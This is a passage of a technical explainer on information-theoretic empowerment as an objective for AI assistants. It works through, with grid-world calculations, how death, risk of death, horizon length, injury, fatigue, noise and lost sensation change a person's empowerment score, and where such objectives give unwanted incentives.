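# Death, injury and temporary incapacity in information-theoretic measures of human empowerment

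## How empowerment measures what a person can do

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can change what that agent later senses. An agent here is anything that senses and acts, such as a bacterium, a robot or a person. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed the measure as a general-purpose drive that would let an animal or a robot with no particular task tell good situations from bad ones. Other researchers have since given it a second use, in which a robot or AI assistant chooses its actions to keep a human's empowerment high.

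An assistant with that objective needs a score for people in every condition, including those who are dead, injured or asleep. A dead person gets zero, which is presumably what a designer would want, and many injuries lower the score. Someone asleep or under anaesthetic can also get zero, even though they will wake in a few hours. Whether the assistant counts an afternoon's sedation as a loss, and how large a loss, depends on details of the definition.

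In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) illustrate the intuition behind the measure by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, and the paper attributes this to preparedness, since it helps to keep options open when nobody knows which ones will matter. Money gives a person more options, as high rank does for a chimpanzee, and empowerment measures such cases on one scale.

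### Actions, world and sensors

The model is a loop with three variables. At each time step t, the person has a sensor reading Sₜ and takes an action Aₜ. The third variable, Rₜ, is the state of the rest of the system, including the mechanics of the person's own body. Aₜ and Rₜ together determine the probabilities of the next state, Rₜ₊₁. That state produces the next sensor reading, and the loop repeats.

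An agent's sensor readings ordinarily influence its actions. To measure empowerment, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv remove that influence in *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year, and treat the agent as free to take any action regardless of what it senses. Empowerment therefore measures what the agent could bring about, rather than what it tends to do.

Empowerment should measure how strongly a person's actions affect their later sensor readings. Counting the available actions would not capture this, because a person with a hundred actions that all have the same perceived result has no control over what they perceive, and because one action can have different results on different occasions. Information theory has a standard quantity for the strength of this relationship.

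### Mutual information and channel capacity

Take a switch with two positions, yes and no, and a lamp that lights for yes. Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable tells about another on average, here the lamp about the press. In symbols,

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) is the uncertainty about the lamp beforehand and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the press. If the person presses yes half the time and the wiring is sound, the lamp carries 1 bit. If the person presses yes nine times in ten, the lamp still follows every press, but an onlooker could have guessed most of them, and the figure drops to 0.47 bit. A person who always presses yes transmits nothing at all.

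The wiring is the same in all three cases. To get a number for the wiring alone, information theorists take the best case over every possible habit of pressing:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y).

This is the channel capacity. For the sound switch it is 1 bit, which an even mix of presses achieves. Mutual information is never negative, so capacity cannot fall below zero.

If 11% of presses go wrong at random, a yes sometimes comes out as a no, or a no as a yes. With an even mix of presses, the lamp is still on half the time, and H(Y) is still 1 bit. But knowing which press the person made no longer determines whether the lamp is on. The remaining uncertainty is 0.11 × log₂(1/0.11) + 0.89 × log₂(1/0.89), about 0.35 + 0.15, or 0.50 bit. Subtracting this from H(Y) leaves a capacity of about 0.5 bit, so a switch that works 89% of the time has lost half its capacity. The loss is so large because the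 person cannot tell which presses went wrong and has to use extra presses to guard against errors in all of them. In the long run, each dependable yes or no takes at least two presses.

When half the presses, at random, produce the opposite of the intended result, an onlooker can't tell from the lamp what the person chose, so the capacity is zero. When every press produces the opposite result, the capacity is back at 1 bit, because the onlooker can infer the choice as reliably as with a working switch. Unlike measures of goal-based power, capacity doesn't depend on whether the person got the result they wanted.

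### The n-step formula

Empowerment applies this idea to a stretch of behaviour. The message is a sequence of n actions, and the received signal is the sensor reading after the last of them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv define

Eₙ = max over p(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁) of I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ),

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions on action sequences, starting from the situation the agent is in now. The number n is the horizon. Because only the reading at step n counts, a fitting name for this quantity is endpoint empowerment. The companion paper already allowed for putting the whole series of readings in place of the last one, an idea that trajectory empowerment develops.

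The standard version is also "open loop", meaning that the agent chooses all n actions at the start and carries them out without observing anything along the way. The formula therefore doesn't count the ability to react.

When nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings that the available action sequences can produce (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*). For noisy worlds, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe it as the logarithm of the "effective" number of successor states. By this measure, the working switch gives two effective futures and the noisy one about 1.4. A disconnected switch gives one, which makes empowerment zero with that switch.

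### A person on a grid

Klyubin and colleagues' first worked example applies to a person as well as a robot. The person stands on a square grid without edges. At each step they stay put or move one cell left, right, forward or back. Every move succeeds, and their only sensor detects their position.

There are 4d cells exactly d steps away, so the person can reach 1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) = 2n² + 2n + 1 cells within n steps. Someone who arrives early can wait, so all of these are possible positions at step n.

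| Horizon n | Action sequences | Reachable cells | Endpoint empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| 4 | 625 | 41 | 5.36 bits |
| 8 | 390,625 | 145 | 7.18 bits |

The scale is logarithmic, so losing one bit means losing half the reachable places, whether the person started with 145 or 10.

The two-step case also shows what the maximisation in the formula does. Of the 25 sequences, five bring the person back to the starting cell, while only one leads to each of the four farthest points. Picking a sequence uniformly at random would therefore favour the starting cell and give a mutual information of 3.54 bits. The maximum of 3.70 bits requires giving more probability to the sequences that go straight outwards, so that all 13 cells are equally likely. The score does not assume that anyone will move this way. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026),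 in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call the maximising behaviour "a device for scoring the state" and separate it from any model of what the human will do.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, illustrate the difference between having an option and taking it. An agent that seeks empowerment may prefer to stand where it could jump off a cliff, because being able to jump adds a possible future. It would not jump, because it would have fewer options at the bottom than at the top.

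A person's empowerment therefore doesn't depend on what they are inclined to do. Someone content to sit in one cell all day has the same 7.18 bits at horizon 8 as someone who paces the grid. A person's condition can change the score only by changing which actions are available, what those actions do to the world and how reliably, or what the person senses at the end of the horizon.

### From a measure to an assistant's objective

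Salge and Polani extended empowerment from a drive for one agent to a rule for how a robot should treat a person. They started from Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm. They argue that a robot cannot reliably interpret a word like "harm", so they looked for a quantity that it could compute instead. In their counterpart to the First Law, the robot chooses its actions to maximise human empowerment, the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the human's sensors.

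From the human's perspective, the robot is part of the rest of the system, and it can increase or reduce the person's channel capacity. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser that cannot hurt the robot bars the human's way. The human's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam so that the human can pass. It is low when the robot crowds the human, because the robot's body takes up places where the human could have gone. When the robot is far away, its exact position makes no difference. They also report a computer game in which a companion character under a similar rule killed enemies that were about to shoot the player. These are small proof-of-principle scenarios, and Salge and Polani do not offer the approach as a complete account of ethical behaviour.

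The usual way to turn the score into conduct is the greedy rule. For each action open to it, the assistant works out the next state, computes the person's empowerment there, and takes the action whose next state scores highest. If an action can have several results, it uses the average:

choose the action a that maximises Σ p(s′|s,a) Eₙ(s′),

where s is the present state, s′ a possible next one, and Eₙ the person's empowerment. The assistant thus looks one step ahead along its own actions, and from there n steps ahead along the person's.

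Suppose a cart blocks one of the four cells next to a person on a grid, and an assistant chooses whatever gives the person the highest expected empowerment over one step. If the assistant leaves the cart alone, the person can be in four places after the next step, including the current cell, which gives an empowerment of 2 bits. Rolling the cart away raises this to five places, or 2.32 bits, so the assistant does it. Now suppose the attempt works only half the time and otherwise tips the cart across two cells, leaving the person three places, or 1.58 bits. The average is then 1.95 bits, which is less than 2, so the assistant does nothing.

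Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) still use a version of this rule, which they call "altruistic", in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. One agent picks the action whose next state gives another agent the highest empowerment, assuming everyone else does nothing in the meantime. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues build the robot's expected behaviour into the channel by averaging over what the robot is likely to do in each state. A robot that reliably holds a door open whenever the person walks up to it then counts as adding to what the person can do.

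Salge and Polani note that this requires the robot to recognise the human, know which actions the human can take and how the human perceives the world, and predict the result of each action.

### Horizon and sensors

The horizon, the number of steps considered, is one of two settings that the theory leaves to the designer. Salge and Polani call it the "central free parameter". A short horizon covers only the agent's immediate surroundings. In a 100-cell maze that Klyubin and colleagues tested, one-step empowerment ranges from 1 bit in a dead end, where the agent can stay or back out, to 2.32 bits at an open junction. At ten steps it ranges from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and the cells with the highest empowerment are roughly those with the shortest average distance to all the others. If the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach every cell from every other, all cells have the same empowerment,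 log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

The horizon determines which consequences an assistant takes into account. The benefit of stopping a bullet or a fall into a pit appears within a few steps. Salge and Polani concede that the robot would need a massively longer horizon to account for things that are unwelcome now but good for the person later. Computing empowerment over such a horizon is hard because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with its length, as the second column of the grid table shows. The length of a step must also be chosen, since eight steps may stand for eight seconds or eight hours.

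The choice of sensors also affects empowerment, though it is easier to overlook. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid that the agent could push. With a horizon of five steps, the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. If its sensor also reports where the box is, the score rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because ending up in the same cell with the box in a different place now counts as a different result. If the sensor reports only the agent's own position, the box doesn't change the score anywhere on the grid. The companion paper gives the example of turning a book's page with the left or right hand, which counts as two different results only for someone who feels their hands as well as registering the open page.

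When an assistant uses the model to measure a person's empowerment, this choice determines which of the person's abilities the assistant will protect. An assistant that used the grid model would protect a person's freedom to move but give no weight to their speech, because no sensor reading in the model depends on speech.

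## Why death scores zero

A dead person's empowerment is zero, because their actions have no effect on anything they later sense, and a channel whose input has no effect on its output has zero capacity. Salge and Polani stress that the designer of an assistant that maximises human empowerment therefore does not have to add a penalty for death. By the same reasoning, some living people also have zero empowerment, and some risks of dying lower a person's empowerment surprisingly little.

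### The proof

Let X be the sequence of actions a person takes up to the horizon, and Y the sensor reading at the end. Suppose every sequence leads to the same probabilities q for Y.

1. Whatever mix of sequences the person uses, the overall probabilities of Y are an average of identical copies of q, which is q again. The uncertainty about Y beforehand, H(Y), is therefore the uncertainty in q.
2. Someone who knows which sequence the person took still faces the probabilities q. The remaining uncertainty, H(Y|X), is also the uncertainty in q.
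3. The mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the difference between two equal numbers. It is zero for every mix of sequences.
4. The capacity is the largest of these values, and all of them are zero.

Models usually treat death as an absorbing state, which a person cannot leave. Every sequence of actions, whatever its length, therefore ends in the same state and gives the same probabilities for the sensor reading. The actions have only one distinguishable outcome, so empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 at every horizon.

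Y can still be uncertain after death. Suppose the reading also records where the body lies, and an undertaker will take it to one of four places with equal probability. Y then has 2 bits of uncertainty, but the dead person cannot influence which place is chosen, so empowerment is still zero.

A model can represent death by leaving a person only one action or by making all their actions ineffective, and empowerment is zero either way. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) simulates agents that can starve, and leaves a dead agent with a single action, doing nothing. Work on empowerment usually keeps the full list of actions and lets the useless ones leave the state unchanged. A person with one action has no choice to transmit, and if every action has the same result, that result carries no information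 about which one the person chose.

Conversely, if two action sequences lead to different probabilities for Y, then Y gives some information about a random choice between them, so the mutual information is above zero. Empowerment is therefore zero exactly when every sequence open to the person leads to the same probabilities for Y.

### Zero without death

A living person can also have zero empowerment. If someone straps the person on the grid to a post for the whole horizon, the person can still attempt all five actions, but each leaves them in the same cell, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. Their state is not absorbing, because someone can undo the straps later. An absorbing state is therefore sufficient for zero empowerment but not necessary.

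Salge and Polani describe a robot with a safety system that switches it off whenever it comes too close to a human. The robot's empowerment is zero within that distance. The human can reactivate the robot by walking away.

The greedy rule gives the same score to an action that kills the person and one that leaves them strapped down beyond the horizon. Any action that leaves the person some control scores higher, but if only those two are available, the rule gives the assistant no reason to choose the straps.

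### Why no condition scores lower

Since capacity cannot fall below zero, no one can score lower than a dead person. Under the greedy rule, an action that is certain to kill the person can tie with other actions but never score higher than them.

A reward-maximising agent has no such floor unless its designer builds one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare their own agents with a reward-maximising agent that receives 1 for each step it is alive and 0 when dead. In some simulations, each reward counts 0.98 times as much as the one before it, so living forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 and being dead is worth 0.

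If a designer instead gives the agent a reward of −1 at every step, to make it hurry, and leaves death at 0, then living forever is worth −50 and the agent does best by dying at once. Death is worth 0 in both designs, so whether the agent avoids it depends on the rewards the designer chooses for living. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the agent's best behaviour unchanged only if the designer also adds it to the reward for being dead.

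Some measures of power average over many possible reward functions instead of fixing one. If the modeller draws each state's reward uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a dead person stays in one state and collects its reward forever, which averages 0.5 per step. Death still gets the lowest score, but that score depends on how the rewards are drawn.

Giving death a score of zero is not enough to discourage it unless zero is the lowest possible score. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues demonstrate this with another agent, whose score drops the further its behaviour departs from choosing evenly among its available actions. Its highest possible score is zero, which it gets by acting at random. A dead agent has only one action, so it cannot depart from choosing evenly and also scores zero. Death is therefore as good as any other condition for this agent, and in the simulation it died very quickly.

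### What a risk of death costs

With a horizon of two steps, the person on the grid can reach 13 cells and has an empowerment of 3.70 bits. Suppose they also have a 10% chance of dying before the horizon whatever they do, and that the death is visible, meaning that the final reading is "dead" instead of the name of a cell.

Nine times in ten, the reading identifies the cell the person chose and carries up to 3.70 bits. One time in ten it is "dead", which gives no information about the choice. On average, the channel carries 0.9 × 3.70 = 3.33 bits. In general, a visible death with fixed probability p reduces the person's bits by a fraction p.

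The loss is a little larger when the death is hard to detect. If the sensor reports only a position, and anyone who dies does so in the starting cell, a reading of that cell could mean that the person died or chose to stay. The capacity is then 3.23 bits.

The result is also 3.33 bits when the assistant's own action carries the risk. If an action has a 10% chance of killing the person and otherwise leaves them with 3.70 bits, the greedy rule scores it as 0.9 × 3.70 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.33 bits.

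These sums let an assistant trade a risk of death against ordinary losses. The 10% risk of death lowers empowerment by 0.37 bit. Blocking three of the 13 cells for certain leaves log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, a loss of 0.38. An assistant that had to choose between the two would accept a one-in-ten chance of the person's death to keep the three cells open.

A longer horizon makes the assistant more cautious. At eight steps, the same 10% risk of death lowers expected empowerment by 0.72 bit, as much as losing 57 of the 145 reachable cells. But death can never lower a person's empowerment by more bits than they had. The zero floor guarantees only that death ranks last among outcomes that are certain to happen. A designer who finds it unacceptable to trade a risk of death against reachable cells has to add a penalty for death or change how the assistant combines the scores.

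### A death the person can choose

Unlike the 10% chance of death, which the person could not control, a death they can choose or avoid can raise their empowerment. If they can choose to die within the two steps, and the death is visible, there are 14 distinguishable outcomes instead of 13, so empowerment rises from 3.70 to log₂ 14 = 3.81 bits. Empowerment depends only on whether outcomes can be told apart, not on what they are like for the person. Once the person has died, their empowerment is zero.

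In Salge and Polani's cliff example, which has this structure, the agent wants the option of jumping but does not use it. They add that if noise makes its footing uncertain, the agent will stay slightly away from the edge.

The grid shows how much noise this takes. Suppose that the person at the edge may also fall by accident, with the same probability p whatever they try to do. The accident makes the 13 cells less dependable. It also blurs the fourteenth outcome, because an onlooker who finds the person dead cannot tell a jump from a fall. For small p the capacity is

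C = log₂(1 + 13 × 2^(−h/(1−p))),

where h = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the uncertainty about whether the accident happens. At p = 1% this gives 3.73 bits, still more than the 3.70 bits of a place with no cliff. At about 1.5% the two effects cancel. At 10% the option of jumping adds nothing, and the score is 3.33 bits, the same as for the death that nobody chose.

An assistant deciding whether to fence off the edge would therefore build the fence if the chance of an accidental fall within the two steps exceeded about 1.5%, and would otherwise leave the edge open. (This assumes that the fence takes away none of the 13 cells.)

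An assistant that keeps the edge open will still hold a person back, if it can, when it predicts that they are about to jump, because the next state is worth zero if they jump and up to 3.81 bits if they don't. But an assistant that always holds people back removes the fourteenth outcome. A calculation that builds the assistant's expected behaviour into the channel, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' does, would then give 13 outcomes again.

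### Horizons longer than a life

A death affects endpoint empowerment only if it happens within the horizon. With a horizon of eight steps, a person who is certain to die at the ninth has 7.18 bits, the same as everyone else on the grid. A longer horizon would include this person's death, but it would also lower the score of everyone who might die of ordinary causes. The table gives results for a person on the grid who has a 10% chance of dying at each step, again with a visible death.

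| Horizon n | Empowerment without death | Chance of being alive at step n | Empowerment with death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 bits | 90% | 2.09 bits |
| 2 | 3.70 bits | 81% | 3.00 bits |
| 4 | 5.36 bits | 66% | 3.52 bits |
| 8 | 7.18 bits | 43% | 3.09 bits |
| 16 | 9.09 bits | 19% | 1.68 bits |
| 32 | 11.05 bits | 3% | 0.38 bits |

The last column is the product of the two before it. As the horizon grows, the logarithm of the number of reachable cells rises slowly, while the chance of being alive falls by a tenth at every step, so empowerment peaks at about four steps and then falls towards zero.

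If the horizon is longer than any possible life, everyone will be dead by step n. The final reading is then "dead" whatever the person did, so the proof applies to everyone. An athlete, a bedridden patient and a corpse all score zero, and an assistant using this horizon would have no reason to help any of them.

This result depends on the choice of sensors. Salge and colleagues point out that early work on empowerment assumed an agent that could perceive the whole state of the world. Empowerment then measures how much the agent can influence the world, including parts that a real agent would never perceive. By this measure, a living person can score above zero at a horizon that falls after their death. Someone who can leave a house to any one of eight heirs has at least 3 bits at such a horizon, as long as the world still differs according to who inherited. A person who is already dead still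 scores zero, because they can no longer change the will.

A designer who takes this approach gets an assistant that protects people's ability to leave lasting traces. With a horizon of several centuries, the assistant would give no weight to an afternoon's walk, or to anything else whose effects fade by then. The result would also depend on details that seem unrelated to power. For example, if the model of the world keeps track of where each body lies, every place a person could die counts as another outcome.

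Counting every sensor reading, not only the last, recovers part of what endpoint empowerment loses, because what a person did on Tuesday remains in the record after they die on Wednesday. But this does not help a designer who wants an average per step over an unlimited future. *Channels That Die* (Varshney, Mitter and Goyal, 2011) proves the relevant result for communication systems that can fail permanently, such as sensor networks that run out of energy or undersea cables that are cut.

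Varshney and colleagues show that a channel that dies at a random time has zero Shannon capacity, even though it starts out alive. The channel carries symbols with some noise until it dies, and from then on the receiver gets a question mark for every symbol. The receiver keeps the whole record of what arrived. Shannon capacity is the most bits per use that a sender can transmit with as few errors as they like, given messages of any length.

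A channel that starts dead has zero capacity. Even if the channel starts alive, it can only end up dead, so the influence of its starting state fades as the message gets longer. A standard theorem shows that the long-run capacity of such a channel doesn't depend on its starting state, so it is also zero when the channel starts alive.

If a channel lasts 10 uses on average and carries at most 1 bit per use, it delivers at most about 10 bits in total. Averaged over 1,000 uses, that is 0.01 bit per use, and over a million uses it is close to zero. A temporary outage doesn't have this effect, because the channel delivers bits again once the outage ends.

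Varshney and colleagues also prove a stronger result for channels that are noisy while alive. No scheme can send even one bit with an arbitrarily low probability of error. The safest scheme is to repeat the bit so that the receiver can take a majority vote. But the channel may die after a few repetitions, which puts a lower limit on the probability of error, however many repetitions the sender plans.

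Instead of capacity, they use a measure they call expected transmission volume. The sender divides the available time into blocks, each carrying one message, and accepts a fixed probability of error, η. Only blocks that finish before the channel dies count towards the volume, which is the expected number of bits in those blocks. It is finite and above zero.

Longer blocks protect better against noise but are more likely to be interrupted. Suppose the switch that fails 11% of the time also has a 10% chance of dying at each press.

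- If the person presses once for each message, 11% of messages are wrong, and the expected volume over the switch's life is 9 bits.
- Pressing three times and taking the majority brings the error down to about 3.4% and the volume to 2.7 bits.
- With five presses the error is about 1.1% and the volume 1.4 bits.

Repetition is a crude method, and Varshney and colleagues look for better sequences of block lengths. They also find that telling the sender whether the channel is still alive does not improve the best result.

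For a mortal person, the transmission volume is the number of tasks they can expect to finish before they die. Unlike endpoint empowerment, it never falls when the window gets longer. The designer must also specify how long one task takes and how much error is tolerable, which the capacity formula does not require.

### Simulated agents that can die

Several groups have built agents that maximise their own empowerment in worlds where they can die, to test whether the zero deters them from dying. Salge and colleagues placed such an agent in a hazardous three-dimensional world of blocks that it could move. The agent had no task and no penalty for dying, but it responded to the hazards by first ensuring its survival and then making more of the world accessible to itself.

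Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016) created the companion character that killed a player's attackers for a dungeon game. In one episode that Salge and Polani reproduce, two enemies threaten the companion and the player at the same time. The companion looks two steps ahead and combines its own empowerment with the player's. It first avoids dying itself, since the player has more health left, then rescues the player, and finally defends itself.

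In another simulation, the player could shoot arrows that would kill the companion. The companion's model of the world treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, so there was always some chance that the player would shoot it. As a result, the companion always avoided the player's line of fire and had an unwelcome tendency to keep away from the player altogether.

The companion fled because the player might shoot it. If the player had five equally likely actions and one was a fatal shot, standing in the line of fire would reduce the companion's expected empowerment by a fifth. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this with a "trust" assumption, which excluded from the companion's model any player action that would destroy all of the companion's empowerment. The companion then became less inclined to flee.

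The deterrent is therefore only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. An assistant protecting a human would have the same problem with third parties. If its model gave every passing driver an even chance of swerving onto the pavement, the assistant would try to keep the person indoors. Assuming that drivers can be trusted would prevent this, but the assistant would then fail to anticipate the occasional driver who does swerve.

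Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare several kinds of agent in an environment of four small rooms, each five cells by five with food in one corner. Each agent spends one unit of energy per step and dies when it runs out. An agent that maximises its empowerment over five steps settles in the middle of a room, where it can reach the most cells. It goes to the food when its energy is low, and alternates between these two places indefinitely.

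The agent received no reward for eating, but the small rooms probably helped it reach food in time. With a horizon of five steps, starvation can affect the score only when the agent has about five units of energy left, and the food is two diagonal moves from the middle of the room. If the food had been 20 steps away, starvation would have affected the score too late for the agent to reach it.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose a different objective, which they call the maximum occupancy principle. Their agent maximizes the total variety of its actions over an unlimited future, with later steps counting for less. A dead agent does nothing forever and so adds zero at every step. Since the variety at a step can't be negative, zero is the lowest possible score here too, but each extra step of life adds to the total. Death at any distance therefore lowers this agent's score, whereas a death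 six steps away doesn't affect the score of a five-step empowerment agent.

In a second environment, the occupancy agent is a mouse that has to leave its shelter to eat while a cat chases it. The mouse often lures the cat around an obstacle and then runs for the food. It circles clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while the reward-maximising mouse, which gets a reward of 1 for each step it is alive, goes clockwise in up to 90% of cases. Both mice stay alive without a special penalty for being eaten, and death has the lowest value for both.

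The experiment does not show which objective is better at survival, because Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues added randomness to the reward-maximising agent until its average lifetime matched the other agent's. They did this to compare how varied the two agents' behaviour was. They also criticise the empowerment agent for lacking variety. When balancing a pole on a cart, where it "died" if the pole tipped more than 36 degrees, it kept the pole close to upright and did little else.

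All of these agents live in worlds small enough for a computer to calculate the score directly. For larger worlds, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) trained an agent with a lower bound on empowerment as its reward. A lower bound cannot exceed the true value, so it cannot give a dead agent a score above zero. But it can underrate a living agent, and a loose bound could make some living conditions score as low as death.

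*C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) adapts the idea to drones and other moving machines. In continuous space without noise, an agent can reach infinitely many distinguishable positions, so the standard formula gives infinity everywhere. *C-STEP* instead takes the logarithm of the volume of space that the agent can reach within a fixed time without hitting anything. It estimates this volume by simulating 150 one-second trajectories from the agent's current position and speed. It then multiplies the agent's reward for getting near its target by log(cV), where V is the volume and c is a coefficient that the designer sets.

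They tested a simulated drone on 100 obstacle maps.

| Training reward | Reached the goal | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation only | 82% | 6.56 s |
| With empowerment, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s |
| With empowerment, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s |
| With empowerment, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s |

The drone with c = 1 also spent about 73% less time within 10 centimetres of an obstacle than the drone without empowerment. In a simpler maze, an agent with the new reward took a wide detour, while the ordinary agent took a narrow short cut and collided more often.

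Daubt and Redder point out that the ordinary agent also had a reason to avoid collisions, because a crash ends the episode and stops the positive rewards. The experiment therefore measures what empowerment adds to an agent that already loses reward by crashing. They did not compare their method with other techniques for safe control, test the differences for statistical significance or fly a real drone.

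Their formula also loses the natural lower bound of zero. The logarithm of a volume can be negative, and log(cV) is positive only when V exceeds 1/c, which is two units of volume for c = 0.5 and a tenth of a unit for c = 10. Below that threshold the agent's reward is negative, while a crash ends the episode with no further penalty. In principle, this brings back the incentive to die quickly that a badly chosen reward creates. The results show no sign of it, since the drone with c = 0.5, which has the highest threshold, did best.

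Daubt and Redder also have to choose how far ahead to simulate. If the trajectories are too long, all of them may end in a collision, and the score no longer distinguishes safe positions from dangerous ones. If they are too short, they provide little information. Their rule of thumb is to look ahead for as long as the machine needs to stop from its top speed.

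## How injury and disability lower the score

Death removes all the distinguishable futures a person could reach, while an injury usually removes only some. The loss in bits depends on the injury, where the person is and what they can sense in the model. An injury can reduce the capacity of the channel from actions to sensor readings by leaving the person with fewer actions, making their actions slower or more likely to fail, or reducing how much they sense of what they do.

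### Fewer and slower actions

With a horizon of eight steps, the person on the open grid can reach 145 cells and has 7.18 bits of empowerment. If an injury stops them moving left, they can reach 81 cells and have 6.34 bits. If they cannot move right either, they can reach only a line of 17 cells and have 4.09 bits. If they instead lose left and back, they can reach 45 cells and have 5.49 bits, because they can still combine moves right and forward. Both injuries remove two of the five actions, so the loss of empowerment depends on which actions are lost as well as how many.

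A person who can move in all four directions but cannot stand still also ends up with 81 cells, because after eight compulsory moves they can only be an even number of cells from where they started. Losing an action that duplicates another does not lower the score. For example, if someone can press a lift button with either hand, and the sensor reading records only which floor they reach, their score stays the same when they lose the use of one hand.

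Now suppose the person keeps all five actions but each move takes two steps instead of one. In eight steps they can make four moves and reach 41 cells, which gives 5.36 bits, a loss of 1.82. At long horizons, the loss from halving a person's speed approaches 2 bits, because half the distance gives about a quarter of the cells. In a corridor, half the distance gives about half the cells, and the loss over eight steps is 0.92 bit. If each move took nine steps, the person could not complete one within the horizon and would score zero, the same as someone who cannot move at all.

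Fatigue limits how much a person can do. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) defines a "feasible empowerment" that can represent this, although the paper applies it to small simulated agents, not people. The agent starts with a budget, each action uses a set amount of it, and the calculation includes only action sequences that stay within it. If a move uses one unit, waiting uses none and a tired person has four units, they can reach 41 cells in eight steps, the same number as the person moving at half speed. At other horizons the two conditions give different scores.

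| Horizon | Uninjured | Half speed | Four moves in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 5.36 bits | 3.70 bits | 5.36 bits |
| 8 steps | 7.18 bits | 5.36 bits | 5.36 bits |
| 16 steps | 9.09 bits | 7.18 bits | 5.36 bits |

An assistant using a four-step horizon would give the tired person the same score as an uninjured one, but with a 16-step horizon it would rate fatigue as much worse than slowness.

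Tsiokos compares the total cost only with the starting budget, and acknowledges that this can make the score too high or too low when an agent can replenish its budget. If each step of rest restored one unit of the tired person's budget, they could make four moves, rest for two steps and then make two more. They could then reach 85 cells, giving them 6.41 bits, about one bit more than with the fixed budget.

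### Noise and lost sensation

Tremor, weakness and poor coordination make a person's actions less reliable, as drunkenness does temporarily. With a horizon of one step, the person on the grid has five actions leading to five cells, or 2.32 bits. If one attempt in five fails and puts the person in one of the other four cells at random, the capacity drops to 1.20 bits, or about 2.3 effective futures. If the person instead fell over whenever an attempt failed, and the sensor reading recorded the fall, the capacity would be 0.8 × 2.32 = 1.86 bits. At the same error rate, undetected errors reduce capacity by more than twice as much as visible ones, because when errors are undetected, any sensor reading could be the result of a failed attempt.

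The open-loop formula exaggerates the effect of noise on people who can see and correct their mistakes. For example, suppose a person can press the switch that fails 11% of the time twice, and each press sets the lamp afresh. If they have to choose both presses in advance, the second press overrides the first, and the lamp still carries 0.50 bit. If they can look at the lamp and press again only when it is wrong, it ends up wrong 1.2% of the time and carries 0.91 bit. Many people with a tremor manage daily tasks by correcting themselves this way.

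Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as combining how much an agent can influence its surroundings with how much of that influence it can detect, two quantities that control engineers usually treat separately. Losing sensation therefore lowers the score even if the person moves as well as before. If the person on the grid can no longer tell how far left or right they have gone, they can distinguish only 17 outcomes, and their empowerment is 4.09 bits, the same as for someone who cannot move sideways. A person who cannot sense their position at all scores zero, although they can still walk to any of the 145 cells.

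A designer can avoid this by measuring how a person's actions affect the state of the world instead of the person's sensors. Both people would then have 7.18 bits again. But the assistant would have no reason to prevent someone from going blind, unless blindness also made their actions less effective.

Spinal cord injuries often remove both movement and sensation. *A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation* (Chandrasekaran, Wandelt and colleagues, 2026) describes a device intended to return both to the hand of a person with complete tetraplegia (paralysis of the arms and legs).

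### What the logarithm does

Halving the number of options lowers the score by only one bit, so someone with many options can lose most of them and keep much of their score. Suppose someone has a million distinguishable outcomes, or 19.9 bits, and an injury takes away 99% of them. The 10,000 that remain give 13.3 bits, two-thirds of the original score. A second, equally severe injury would leave 100 outcomes and 6.6 bits, and the score gets close to zero only when almost every option is gone.

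Bits from independent abilities add up. If the person on the grid can also say one of four words, wherever they are, they have 145 × 4 = 580 distinguishable outcomes, or 9.18 bits. Losing the ability to speak lowers the score by 2 bits, and losing the ability to walk lowers it by 7.18.

An extra outcome adds more empowerment for someone who has few. One more reachable cell adds 0.01 bit for a person with 145 cells and 0.58 bit for a person with two. An assistant that could clear only one obstacle would therefore clear it for the person with two cells. A new outcome adds at most one bit, when a person goes from one outcome to two. A paralysed person with no means of responding gains this much from a first reliable way to say yes or no.

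### The same body in different surroundings

Empowerment depends on both the body and its environment, so the same injury can leave the score unchanged in one place and remove nearly all of it in another. On level ground, a wheelchair user who covers one cell per step can reach the same 145 cells as someone on foot. If the chair can also go twice as fast, its user can reach 545 cells and has 9.09 bits, more than the walker.

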